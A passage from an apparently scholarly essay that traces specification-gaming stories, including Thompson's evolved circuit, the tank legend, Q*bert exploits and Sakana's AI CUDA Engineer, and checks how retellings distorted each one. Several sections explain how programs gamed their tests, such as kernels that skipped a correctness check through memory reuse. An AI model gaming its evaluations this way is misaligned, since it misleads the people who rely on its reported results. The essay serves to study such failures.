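The estimate stands in for a real test, so it could have loopholes too. A candidate unlike any that the researchers have tried on the robot might get too favourable an estimate. They can guard against this by testing the search's current best candidates on the robot and updating the estimate, which takes robot time, but far less than testing every candidate. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) uses the approach this way as part of a method that evolves a whole collection of walking gaits in a single run.

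### Why these loopholes reached print

Sims's creatures were never meant to leave the simulator, so he could finish his experiments once they moved convincingly on film. Roboticists, however, needed controllers that worked on real robots. An error that raised a controller's score in simulation lowered its performance on the robot. Researchers could measure that loss, and reducing it was a publishable result.

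Feldt and the seismic team had no such gap to close, but each found a use for the failure. Feldt's search was valuable because software engineers want to find faults, and the seismic team's fitness function was worth debugging because experts rely on it. Writing about the use of a failure did not always mean reporting the incident itself. Feldt could explain his method without the overflow, and he left it out. Jakobi and colleagues needed the robot that turned exactly 90 degrees, because it was their evidence that the noise level had to be right.

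## Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit: what retelling does to a published result

Roboticists had to worry about controllers that relied on errors in a simulator. Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, evolved an electronic circuit without a simulator, testing every candidate on a real chip. The winning circuit relied on physical effects that chip designers normally try to avoid. He described it at a conference in 1996, and people have retold the story ever since. Lehman and colleagues wrote that oral tradition is "prone to error and outright loss". Thompson's circuit is a good case for testing this claim because readers can compare each retelling with the original.

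### Telling two tones apart without a clock

The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells. Software can change what each cell does and how the cells connect. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a 10-by-10 corner of a 64-by-64 grid. Each candidate circuit was a string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell. The circuit received a square wave, a signal that jumps between high and low, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. Its output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other.

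Thompson allowed no components outside the chip and no clock, which would have made it easy to time the waves and tell the tones apart. Each cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, so a signal could pass through all 100 cells in half a microsecond, but a single cycle of the faster tone lasts 200 times as long. Thompson reports that many people thought the task couldn't be done.

He used a population of 50. Each candidate received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and a device called an integrator added up the output voltage during each burst. If $i_t$ is the reading for burst $t$, and $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the sets of 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts, the score was proportional to

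$$\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|.$$

The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ closed a loophole. A circuit that merely connected its input to its output would be high half the time for either tone, so it should have scored zero. But the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, and with equal constants these useless circuits scored well enough that evolution got stuck on them. Thompson set the constants about 0.7% apart so that a plain connection scored zero. He explained this in two sentences, so of the three classes set out earlier, this loophole belongs with those published in passing.

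The best of the first 50 random circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the tone. By generation 220 the best circuit was roughly copying its input, and by generation 2,800 its only fault was rapid glitching on one tone. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson let the program continue and took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one, a choice he described as arbitrary. The run took two to three weeks, mostly because each test lasted five seconds.

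### Cells with no connection to the output

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell fixed and tried another. Some cells in the top left corner had too little individual effect for the program to detect, although fixing all of them noticeably harmed performance. Thompson checked these by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. He ended up with a working circuit of 32 cells.

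Some of the cells that he could not fix without changing the circuit's behaviour had no path of connections to the output. Fixing one of those in the top left corner caused only stray pulses or a slight delay. Fixing the one at the bottom right disrupted the circuit severely, although no other cell used its output. Thompson thought that these cells probably affected their immediate neighbours, and he named the power-supply wiring and electromagnetic coupling as "possible mechanisms".

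The circuit had no clock, so it depended on the natural delays of its components, which change with temperature. It worked perfectly over the 10°C range that the population had experienced during evolution. To test it outside that range, Thompson heated the chip with a 60-watt bulb and, on a cool evening, cooled it by opening all the laboratory windows. At 43°C, about 12 degrees above the chip's usual temperature, the output for the faster tone dropped to zero for a small fraction of the time. At 23.5°C, the slower tone produced similar brief errors.

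Thompson also asked whether the circuit would fail on another chip of the same model, since no two chips are exactly alike. In this paper he ran a milder test, loading the final population onto a different part of the same chip. The circuit that had been best did about 7% worse there. Another member of the population was almost perfect in the new position, and after 100 more generations the population recovered fully.

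### What a later analysis explained

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later worked out roughly what the grey cells did. All of them lay on or next to the paths of signals whose timing was critical. When they varied the delays on these paths in a simulation, the output went wrong in much the same way as when they interfered with the grey cells. They also reported that the circuit did worse on another chip of the same model.

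The bigger puzzle was how the circuit measured time. It responded to how long the input stayed high, which was about half a millisecond for the slower tone and a twentieth of a millisecond for the faster one. Within tens of nanoseconds of the input going high, the whole circuit stopped switching. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input dropping, its output was correct. Something on the chip must have changed steadily while the circuit was inactive.

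Thompson and Layzell looked for very short pulses circulating unseen and found none. They also ruled out the chip heating itself. A simulated copy of the circuit didn't work, and neither did one they built from separate small chips. They guessed that a stray electric charge slowly built up or drained away during the pulse, but they could not confirm it.

### Four retellings

Clive Davidson's *Creatures from primordial silicon* (*New Scientist*, 1997) and Gary Taubes's *Evolving A Conscious Machine* (*Discover*) both quote Thompson at length. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) is a popular web article. The 2018 collection has a paragraph comparing the circuit with an anecdote from Babak Hodjat. Hodjat's evolved program solved a problem with seemingly too few rules by relying on the order in which the software evaluated them.

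| Detail | Thompson's paper | Davidson | Taubes | Damn Interesting | Lehman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generations | Faultless from about 4,100; ran to 5,000 | 4,100 | 5,000 | Just over 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Working cells | 32 | 32 and "a further five" | 32 | 37 | No number |
| Effect of disabling unconnected cells | Slight to severe | Circuit stopped working | Cells affected performance | Any one of the five was vital | Performance fell |
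| Cause | Two possibilities | Capacitive or inductive effect, possibly | Electromagnetic coupling, most likely | Magnetic flux, most likely | Electromagnetic coupling |
| Temperature | Perfect over 10°C, brief errors outside | Works only over 10°C | Fails after a few degrees | No mention | Works only at the laboratory's temperatures |
| Different location | 7% worse elsewhere on the chip | Unreliable elsewhere on the chip | Fails on another chip | Unreliable on other chips | Exploited quirks of one chip |

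All four kept the outline of the story, in which a strange circuit evolved to do its job and some of its cells mattered although they seemed to have no way of affecting the output.

The figure of 37 cells probably comes from adding Davidson's two numbers. Taubes, who counted the grey cells among the 32, seems to be right, because Thompson drew them as part of the working circuit and gave its size as 32. Damn Interesting follows Davidson closely and even describes the same generations. Davidson describes the output at generation 1,400 as "mostly high" for one tone and "mostly low" for the other. The web article turns this into a success rate of more than 50%, which Thompson never measured, since his score compared voltages. The article also describes the chip as having 100 cells, but Thompson used 100 of its 4,096.

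Retellings made the unconnected cells sound more important. Thompson had found that their effects ranged from slight to severe. Davidson wrote that the circuit stopped working without the five cells, and in the web article, losing any one of them was enough to stop it. Retellings also presented the physical cause with increasing certainty. Thompson had suggested two possibilities. Taubes's article presented one of them as likely, perhaps because Thompson had come to favour it by then, and Lehman and colleagues state it as a fact.

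They also changed how Thompson made the discovery. In their version, he disabled everything outside the "main powered circuit", assuming that disconnected elements would have no effect, and was surprised when performance fell. In his paper, he left the unconnected cells out of one diagram on that assumption, but he used a program to test cells one by one on the chip before deciding which to leave disabled. An expert surprised when a natural assumption fails makes a better story than a systematic test. The events they describe might have happened at some stage, but the paper they cite doesn't report them. Although they describe their collection as fact-checked, Thompson isn't one of its authors.

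Taubes exaggerated the circuit's fragility. It still gave the right output most of the time at 12 degrees above its usual temperature, and it did worse on another chip but did not necessarily fail. The web article's statement that the circuit was unreliable on other chips is closer to what Thompson and Layzell found, though the statement may have started as a misreading of Davidson, who was describing moving the circuit within one chip.

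None of the four retellings mentions the loophole that Thompson closed with his two constants. That loophole is the only part of the experiment that fits the usual pattern of these stories, in which a useless result gets a high score. The final circuit did exactly what he wanted. The two later retellings also leave out the puzzle of how an inactive circuit could keep track of time, although Thompson and Layzell had described it by then. Both present the grey cells as the mystery.

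Taubes, on the other hand, reports that some of Thompson's circuits had come to depend on the activity of the computer running the evolutionary algorithm, and that one failed at a public demonstration after Thompson changed the program slightly. Thompson doesn't mention this in his paper on the tone circuit, so a reader can't use the paper to check the story.

Other retellings are more careful or have different faults. Science Frontiers (1998) covered the result in a few sentences, but kept the 32 cells and presented electromagnetic coupling as Thompson's guess. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), writing for specialists in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, said that the circuit used 100 of the chip's 24,000 logic gates. The 24,000 is probably an estimate that counts each cell as several gates. If so, they were comparing cells with gates.

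Whitley and colleagues retold the experiment and also measured how much chips of the same type differ. Work of this kind had largely stopped after Xilinx discontinued Thompson's chip, because manufacturers no longer published which bits controlled which parts of their hardware. Outsiders eventually worked this out for a modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley and colleagues loaded the same hand-designed oscillator onto four iCE40 chips and measured frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. This supports Thompson's suspicion that a circuit evolved on one chip might do worse on another of the same type. A year later, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) described a new tone discriminator, evolved on an iCE40 by replicating Thompson's experiment, which his paper had described in enough detail for other people to try 25 years later.

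### The neural network that learned the weather

A better-known story from artificial intelligence has no such paper behind it. It has the same moral as many loophole stories, though it involves no evolution. The US Army is supposed to have trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network did well even on photographs that were not used in training, but failed on a new set. Eventually somebody noticed that all the photographs with tanks came from a sunny day and all those without tanks from a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

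In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected dozens of versions of the tank story and looked for the original. The earliest recorded telling Branwen found was apparently by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in a 1991 BBC documentary. In 1992, an article by him and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a "legend", but Hubert's book of the same year dropped that word. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks*, had found a set of tank images that looked like a possible source, but rejected it because the story was already in print in 1992.

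The versions differ in almost every detail. In the Dreyfus version, the tanks were in the sunny photographs, but the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that the story might not be true, put them in the cloudy ones. Other tellers replaced the weather with the angle of the shadows in the morning and afternoon, or with two rolls of film developed differently. In some versions, the network had to tell American tanks from Russian ones. In a version by N. Katherine Hayles, who also wrote about Sims's creatures, it had to tell real tanks from plywood copies. Depending on the version, the researchers discovered the mistake within hours, during a demonstration to the military, or when robot tanks started shooting at everything. One person remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network.

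Branwen traces the tank story to a question at a talk. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky that the story came from him. He said that about half a century earlier, in Los Angeles, he had heard a speaker describe a network that detected tanks in photographs. Fredkin told the speaker that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, and suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright from dim. He did not claim that anyone had shown this to be true.

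Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did real research of this kind at Philco-Ford, where they worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs, and they published a paper in 1964. According to Kanal, the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Branwen points out that the group's image processing removed differences in overall brightness, so their system probably couldn't have made the famous mistake. In Branwen's reconstruction, people repeated Fredkin's question until it became a statement, and Kanal and Randall could not correct it because their later results were secret.

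This is plausible, but it has gaps. Fredkin was recalling an event from 50 years earlier, could have heard the finished story in the meantime, and did not name the speaker. The link to Kanal and Randall is Branwen's inference. The contradictions show that most versions must be wrong in some detail, and the missing source is a good reason to doubt them all, but neither rules out that a military network once made such a mistake.

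The mistake in the tank story can happen. Branwen quotes Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist whose students photographed insects in alcohol, one species at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, and the program learned to identify the species by the bubbles. Dietterich was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)". His account is a better warning than the tank story because it is first-hand and comes from a named researcher.

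Two stories are too few to show how often retelling introduces errors, or whether speech distorts a story more than print does. The tank story probably changed a lot in conversation before 1991, but nobody wrote those versions down. The changes to the story of Thompson's circuit all appeared in writing, two of them in articles by journalists who had talked to him.

When a result has been published, readers can check retellings against the original. Anyone who reads that the circuit had 37 cells, or that it failed when the temperature changed by a few degrees, can look up Thompson's paper and correct the mistake. Branwen did the same for a story closely related to the tank story, a 2017 article about a network that was supposed to tell wolves from dogs but had learned to look for snow. The article presented this as an accident, but the researchers had written in their 2016 paper that they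 trained the bad network on purpose, to see whether people would notice. No such document exists for the tank story, so even basic details, such as whether the sun was shining, can't be checked.

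## The 2018 collection of anecdotes: how it was made and what it can show

Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic set out to record their field's stories while the people who had run the experiments could still tell them. The tank story, by contrast, was traced so late that the best available witness was recalling a talk from half a century earlier. The 2018 collection is now the main source for several stories that nobody published when they happened.

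### An open call that offered authorship

Lehman and colleagues trace the idea for the collection to Elizabeth Ostrowski, who suggested it in the Digital Evolution laboratory at Michigan State University more than a decade before the collection came out. They took their method from Tim Taylor, who had earlier rebuilt Sims's virtual creatures with Colm Massey. For a 2016 review of artificial life on the web, Taylor put out an open call for material and made co-authors of everyone whose contribution he accepted.

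The organisers sent a call to mailing lists for digital evolution and received 90 submissions. They chose some of these for what they called a "greatest hits" collection. The contributors of the chosen submissions became co-authors, so the article has 53 authors. Co-authorship gave people a reason to write down stories that had no place in an ordinary paper.

The first version of the collection went online in March 2018, and the journal *Artificial Life* published the final one in 2020. At the end of that March, Lehman and colleagues counted 27 anecdotes. In the journal, they counted 32, from over 50 researchers. The journal version has only 27 headings, but several cover more than one experiment, so the increase may partly reflect a different way of counting.

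The tone changed too. The category "selection gone wild" became "misspecified fitness functions". Improbable Research's *Artificial Life Breeds Surprising Duh Moments for Its Programmers* preserves a passage from the March version in which the wall-climbing robots of the video game NERO finally adopt "the more respectful policy of politely walking around walls". In the journal version, the policy is "more physically realistic". Lehman and colleagues had complained that surprise fits poorly with the objective language of scientific papers, and the journal version leaves out some of their own jokes.

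### Loopholes are fewer than half of the stories

The journal version sorts the stories into four categories.

| Category | Headings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | 5 | Creatures that fell over instead of walking; organisms that played dead |
| Unintended debugging | 6 | Twitching swimmers; a distant move that crashed opponents |
| Exceeded experimenter expectations | 8 | An organism that counted its steps; a robot that walked on its elbows |
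| Convergence with biology | 8 | Parasitic programs; doubled genomes |

The first two categories have 11 headings, covering about 16 projects if all the GenProg stories count as one. The heading on robot arms with disabled parts isn't about loopholes, because both arms did the job the researchers had set. That leaves 10 of the 27 headings, or 37%, that are about loopholes.

The other categories show how much the label depends on what the researcher wanted. Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could sense food beneath them and the direction of the next turn, but not the end of the trail, so the researchers expected even the best ones to take one step too many and lose a few points. One organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping at the end.

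On a longer trail, it would presumably have stopped too early. Like the networks that ignored the food in front of them and relied on food and poison alternating, it used a regularity in the test. Lehman and colleagues count it as an elegant solution but the networks' strategy as a loophole, because Ellefsen's team had wanted the networks to learn.

Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to have many gaits in case it was damaged. Their algorithm searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. One combination required all six feet to stay off the ground, which the team thought impossible. The simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This met the requirement because the test ignored the first few tenths of a second, when the robot was presumably still turning over. A team that needed the robot to stay upright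 would have called this a loophole.

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The classic design steers gently left and right, but many of the evolved robots spun towards the light in loops. Watson and Ficici found that a large share of the possible controller settings produced spinning and only a tiny share produced the classic steering, so evolution was much more likely to find spinning. Spinning also worked better at high motor speeds, because the classic robots could not adjust quickly enough.

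In the biology category, the story closest to a loophole is about "bloat". In early genetic programming, evolved programs filled up with code that did nothing, until the huge programs took so long to test that the search slowed to a crawl. The useless code protected the rest. If $c$ of a program's $n$ instructions matter, a random change to one instruction damages a working part with a probability of at most

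$$\frac{c}{n}.$$

If a program has 20 working instructions, adding 180 useless ones reduces the share of changes that hit a working instruction from all of them to one in ten. The useless instructions do not raise the program's own score, but they make its offspring more likely to keep that score. In a related experiment, researchers let the mutation rate evolve, expecting better results, but the populations evolved to stop mutating.

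In other stories in this category, the researcher had set no goal that a program could subvert. Thomas Ray expected to spend years adjusting Tierra, his system of self-copying programs, before anything interesting happened. But the first run that did not crash produced parasites, short programs that had lost their copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Such parallels with living things support the organisers' argument that digital evolution is relevant to biology, but they have little to do with faulty fitness functions.

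### Two ways to score in Q*bert

One story in the collection was never part of an oral tradition. Chrabąszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, tested whether a simple, decades-old evolutionary algorithm could match a specialised one from the company OpenAI at Atari video games. A neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, written together as $\theta$, chose the moves. In each round, the program made 798 copies of the network with random changes $\epsilon$, let each copy play, and moved $\theta$ towards the 50 that scored best:

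$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma \sum_{j=1}^{50} w_j\,\epsilon_j.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes, and the weights $w_j$ are larger for better players. The fitness function was the game's own score.

In Q*bert, the player hops between platforms while enemies chase it. One evolved player collected some points and then stopped progressing through the level. Instead, it waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died, which earned points, and the player did this over and over.

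Another player finished the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the second level, but the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record for a program at about 24,000. Chrabąszcz and colleagues did not know why the game behaved like this.

They trained their algorithm on the game three times. The best network averaged 263,242 points over 30 test games, with a standard deviation of 433,050, while the other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The standard deviation is so large because the best network scored poorly in 22 of its 30 games. Eight games at about 980,000 points and 22 in the low thousands give roughly the published average.

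The bug probably did not help the algorithm in the formal comparison, because the team used a statistical test based on ranks. Such a test ignores the size of a winning margin, so eight huge scores could not make up for 22 poor ones.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues mainly compared the two algorithms, but they gave the bug more than a passing mention. They described both players in a section on interesting behaviour, with links to videos, and published the work at a major AI conference that year. The press had reported the bug by the end of February 2018, before the collection appeared. According to Silicon UK's *‘Evolutionary’ AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive*, Warren Davis, who had worked on the arcade version of Q*bert, told the BBC that the behaviour didn't look right but he doubted the arcade game would do the same.

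According to the paper, the player that jumped off the edge lost a life, and killing the enemy earned enough points to win one back. According to the collection, the game failed to count the jump as a lost life because of a known bug. Chrabąszcz and Hutter co-wrote both accounts, so the second may be a correction, but Lehman and colleagues don't present it as one. If the paper's version is right, the game worked as designed and the player exploited its scoring rules, so the case would be classified as a bad measure and not a bug.

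The collection also leaves out the 22 games in which the million-point trick failed, a detail Silicon UK included. The Next Web, by contrast, described the Q*bert exploit in *AI evolves solutions to environmental challenges just like living creatures do* just before stating that most of these tales had been unpublished until then.

### Favourites cannot give a rate

The Q*bert paper gives the number of games this one network played, so readers can work out how often the bug appeared in those games, but they can't work out a similar rate for the collection as a whole.

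Suppose loopholes make up a share $q$ of all the surprises that researchers in the field have had, and that a loophole is $k$ times as likely as any other surprise to end up in the collection. Ten loophole headings against 17 others would then imply

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{10}{17k}.$$

If people were as likely to submit a loophole as any other surprise ($k = 1$), loopholes make up 37% of surprises. If they were five times as likely to submit a loophole, because cheating makes a better story ($k = 5$), the share is about 11%. If they were one fifth as likely, because they are embarrassed by their bugs ($k = 1/5$), it is about 75%. We can't determine $k$ from the collection. Even a correct $q$ would leave out experiments in which nothing surprising happened, since nobody submits stories about those.

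The sample also leans towards people the organisers knew. At least seven of the 27 headings include work that Clune or Misevic co-authored. This is natural for a call that went out through their own field's mailing lists, but different organisers would probably have produced a different collection. The project was meant to rescue unpublished stories, but if each of the 90 submissions held one story, it left out 58.

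None of this is evidence against the individual accounts, and first-hand testimony, such as Sims's explanation of his twitching swimmers, adds a good deal to them. But Lehman and colleagues don't explain how they checked the stories, and the mismatches with Feldt's and Thompson's papers remained in the published collection.

Lehman and colleagues warn readers about hindsight bias, the tendency, after learning an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. Someone who has just read that tall creatures score well by falling over may feel that Sims should have seen it coming. They ask readers to allow for this bias, and argue that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. That argument is reasonable for a note written the same week, but an experimenter looking back after 20 years also knows the outcome, and has often told the story many times. Whether a loophole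 occurred, such as GenProg's program deleting the trusted file, doesn't depend on how surprised anyone was.

Lehman and colleagues proposed a survey of how often researchers are surprised. They recognised that it would still rely on self-reports, and suggested recording physiological signals while people worked, though they expected this to be expensive.

Such a survey would be a poor measure of loopholes no matter how it recorded surprise. The organisers say that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do. Those researchers should therefore be surprised less often, even if their fitness functions have as many loopholes. A more useful survey would ask a sample of teams how many experiments they had run and how often they had changed the fitness function or simulator because of what a winner did. Many teams could answer from records rather than memory.

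### Earlier lists

Lehman and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had published a collection of such anecdotes before. But Armstrong (2015) had already posted a short list, *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, on the discussion forum LessWrong to prompt thought about how future AI might misbehave.

Most of Armstrong's examples came from other branches of AI. They included a Tetris program that paused the game so that it would never lose, and a simulated soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball, so it stood next to the ball and vibrated. Eurisko, a 1980s program that invented its own rules of thumb, was more like artificial evolution. One of its "mutant" rules looked for the most valuable ideas in the system and listed itself as their creator, which raised its own rating.

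The bicycle in Armstrong's list is a clear case of a bad measure. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. They rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalise riding away from it, so the program learned to ride in small circles.

A simplified version shows why. If the goal is far away, a circle of radius $r$ takes the bicycle $2r$ closer on one half of each lap and $2r$ further away on the other half. With one point per metre of progress, $n$ laps earn

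$$R = 2rn,$$

which has no upper limit. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points once, and circles with a radius of 5 metres overtake that after 100 laps. An equal penalty for riding away would make each lap worth nothing.

Armstrong worked largely from printed sources. Randløv and Alstrøm had described their circling bicycle in a 1998 paper, and the Eurisko story came from a 1984 magazine article. People working on reinforcement learning had published some of their loopholes where an outsider could find them.

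In the replies, one commenter quoted Sims's printed precaution against his creatures falling over. The commenter added from memory the story behind it, which Sims had not printed: the first winners had grown very tall and toppled towards the target. A reply then quoted the passage from N. Katherine Hayles about the paddles and the tall creatures.

Other lists were circulating by early 2018. AI Impacts' *Examples of AI systems producing unconventional solutions* (2018) dates from 11 February, a month before the collection of anecdotes, and describes itself as highly incomplete. Catherine Olsson, an AI researcher, kept a private list, which Simonite (2018) mentioned in *Wired*.

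The 2018 collection's claim to be first holds only in a narrow sense. Armstrong had already published a list of similar stories, in the ordinary meaning of "published". The 2018 collection was much larger, dealt specifically with evolution and drew on the people who had done the work. No earlier list appears to have had all three of these features.

### Krakovna's list and the stories' new sources

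People worried about AI safety quickly took up the collection. In *The many ways AIs behave badly*, Armstrong recommended it to readers of his earlier list. He stressed that its examples came from existing programs, not from theoretical arguments about a future superintelligence. He also pointed to a central list that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, had begun maintaining.

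Krakovna collects cases of "specification gaming", which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The paper compares it to a student copying someone else's homework to get a good mark. The term covers loopholes exploited by evolved programs and by programs trained in other ways.

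The list had 30 examples when Krakovna posted it in April 2018. A copy saved in April 2024 as *Specification Gaming Examples* has 62, the newest from 2021. Fourteen of these (23%) come from the 2018 collection, making that collection one of the list's largest sources. The seismic survey with its impossible piles of rock is not on the list, although the title of the paper by Mansanne's team mentioned that kind of loophole.

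The list also has evolutionary cases that the collection lacks, and some of these had been in print for years. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell published "The Evolved Radio". An evolutionary algorithm was supposed to configure a circuit as an oscillator, which generates a regular signal of its own. It instead produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Under the three classes set out earlier, this was a loophole published as a finding. The list includes a 2008 paper by Christoph Salge and colleagues about evolved players of a strategy game. Losing made a player less likely to survive selection, so several evolved ways to crash the game.

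One column of the list gives the researchers' own earlier publication as the "original source" for 12 of the 14 cases from the collection. This is Feldt's 1998 paper for the aircraft brakes and Sims's 1994 paper for the twitching swimmers and colliding corners. Neither paper describes those loopholes. Lehman and colleagues had cited the papers for the experiments, but the list gives them as sources for the stories. Another column credits the collection, but a reader who looked only at the dates would conclude that these loopholes had been in print since the 1990s.

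Popular versions also changed the stories. AI Weirdness' *When algorithms surprise us* (2018), under the label "Clap to fly", reports that Sims's jumpers flew into the air whenever they knocked two body parts together, but in the collection the corners had to touch in a certain way. Krakovna's list, which credits both the blog and the collection, calls this case "clapping".

The clearest error came from Armstrong's list. He had later added a report that computer-controlled ships in the space game *Elite Dangerous* had suddenly attacked players with absurdly powerful weapons. The cause was a software fault, although the report sounded as if a program had learned to build better guns. In the replies to *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, a commenter found an explanation by Mark Allen, a programmer on the game. Each weapon stored a reference to the data describing it, and after a fault in the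 way ships passed from one player's computer to another, that reference could point to a different weapon's data. In one of Allen's tests, a huge plasma cannon fired continuously, at the rate of a beam laser.

The 2024 copy of Krakovna's list still included the weapons, with a quotation attributing them to a networking problem. Simonite left out the networking problem in *Wired* and wrote that algorithms had exploited flaws in the game's rules "to invent powerful new weapons".

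## The AI CUDA Engineer: a loophole first announced as a success

The newest example in the 2024 copy of Krakovna's list dates from 2021. Since then, several research groups have used large language models to write the variations in an evolutionary algorithm. A random change to a program usually breaks it, but a language model can rewrite the program so that it still runs and is sometimes better. The fitness function still decides which versions survive, so a program can survive by exploiting any loophole in it.

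In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that a system of this kind could make common AI computations 10 to 100 times faster. Within four days, the company acknowledged that some of the evolved programs had avoided the test for correct answers.

### How the system scored a program

The AI CUDA Engineer writes kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. CUDA is the chipmaker Nvidia's platform for writing them. Many AI researchers use the ready-made operations in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, but a kernel written for a particular job can be faster.

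In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested the system on KernelBench, a public set of 250 PyTorch tasks that range from single operations to whole neural networks. A language model first translated each task into a working kernel. The system then showed several language models up to five earlier kernels that had passed the test, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asked them for a better one. It produced 40 kernels per task in this way, four at a time.

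A kernel passed the test if its output matched PyTorch's to within a small tolerance. Its score was then

$$S = \frac{t_{\text{PyTorch}}}{t_{\text{kernel}}},$$

so a kernel that took half as long as PyTorch scored 2. This ratio has no upper limit, and a kernel that skips the computation takes almost no time. The whole experiment therefore depended on the test rejecting every kernel that hadn't done the work.

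### An exploit that a Twitter user found

The project page for *The AI CUDA Engineer* reports speedups of up to 381 times on instance normalization, which rescales numbers to a common average and spread. It also reports speedups of up to 147 times on multiplying lower triangular matrices, in which every number above the diagonal is zero.

Sakana also published about 30,000 of the kernels, so outsiders could run them. The Twitter user @main_horse tested some and helped show that the system was cheating. Lange and colleagues credited this user in a corrected version of the paper, which still has its original date of 20 February. They wrote that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a small percentage of cases.

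The correction doesn't explain how the exploit worked, but a test that reuses memory can allow one like it. Suppose the test runs PyTorch first, releases the memory that holds the correct answer, and then gives the same memory to the kernel for its output. A kernel that writes nothing there will return PyTorch's answer, and do so very quickly.

A chart in the corrected paper shows a speedup of about 4 for instance normalization. For the triangular matrices, the best of several set-ups reached about 4.5. The project page still shows 381 and 147 for these tasks. Both the page and the corrected paper give a median speedup of 1.34 across all 250 tasks. The medians can match because a median doesn't change when the largest value falls from 381 to 4.

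Lange and colleagues also wrote that they had checked their best kernels on a range of inputs and looked for code that exploited the test. If they did this before the announcement, they missed what @main_horse found.

The company soon issued a longer statement, which the technology site Hackster quoted on 24 February in an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The company now said that the exploit had worked "in a number of cases", without mentioning a small percentage, and that the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It said it had closed many of these loopholes, whereas the corrected paper had implied that it had closed them all.

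Clark (2025) reported the speedups and the exploit together in the newsletter *Import AI 401*, published the same day, when the story was four days old. He attributes a sentence about the exploit to the Twitter user, but it is word for word from the company's statement.

There was already some reason to doubt the original numbers. Six days before the date on Sakana's paper, *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) described a similar experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR got a speedup of about 2 on KernelBench by taking the best result from several models. According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarises a report in Nikkei Asia, Ha later expected gains of 10% to 100%, which would be a speedup of between 1.1 and 2.

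### A task whose answer is always zero

The abstract of the corrected version still highlights speedups of at least 50x for two kinds of task. One is multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on the diagonal. Multiplying two full matrices with $n$ rows and columns takes about $n^3$ multiplications, but if one of them is diagonal, $n^2$ are enough. A large speedup is believable if the PyTorch version was doing the full multiplication, but it would then be due more to a wasteful baseline than to the system's skill.

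The other kind is more doubtful. Its fastest example combines a three-dimensional convolution, a group normalization and an average. Group normalization takes a group of $m$ numbers $x_i$, subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their spread $\sigma$. The average of the results is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{\mu-\mu}{\sigma} = 0.$$

In an untrained network, the output is therefore zero for every input, so a kernel can return zero without computing the slow convolution. In a trained network, the normalization also includes learned adjustments, so zero would usually be wrong. This calculation isn't from the paper, but it would explain how a kernel could be 112 times as fast as PyTorch.

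If so, the problem here was a bad measure, whereas the memory exploit relied on a bug. The system reached 112 at the translation stage, before evolution began and without being prompted for speed. Sims's creatures needed generations of selection to exploit his simulator, but a language model that can do some algebra may take a shortcut on its first attempts.

### The revised paper

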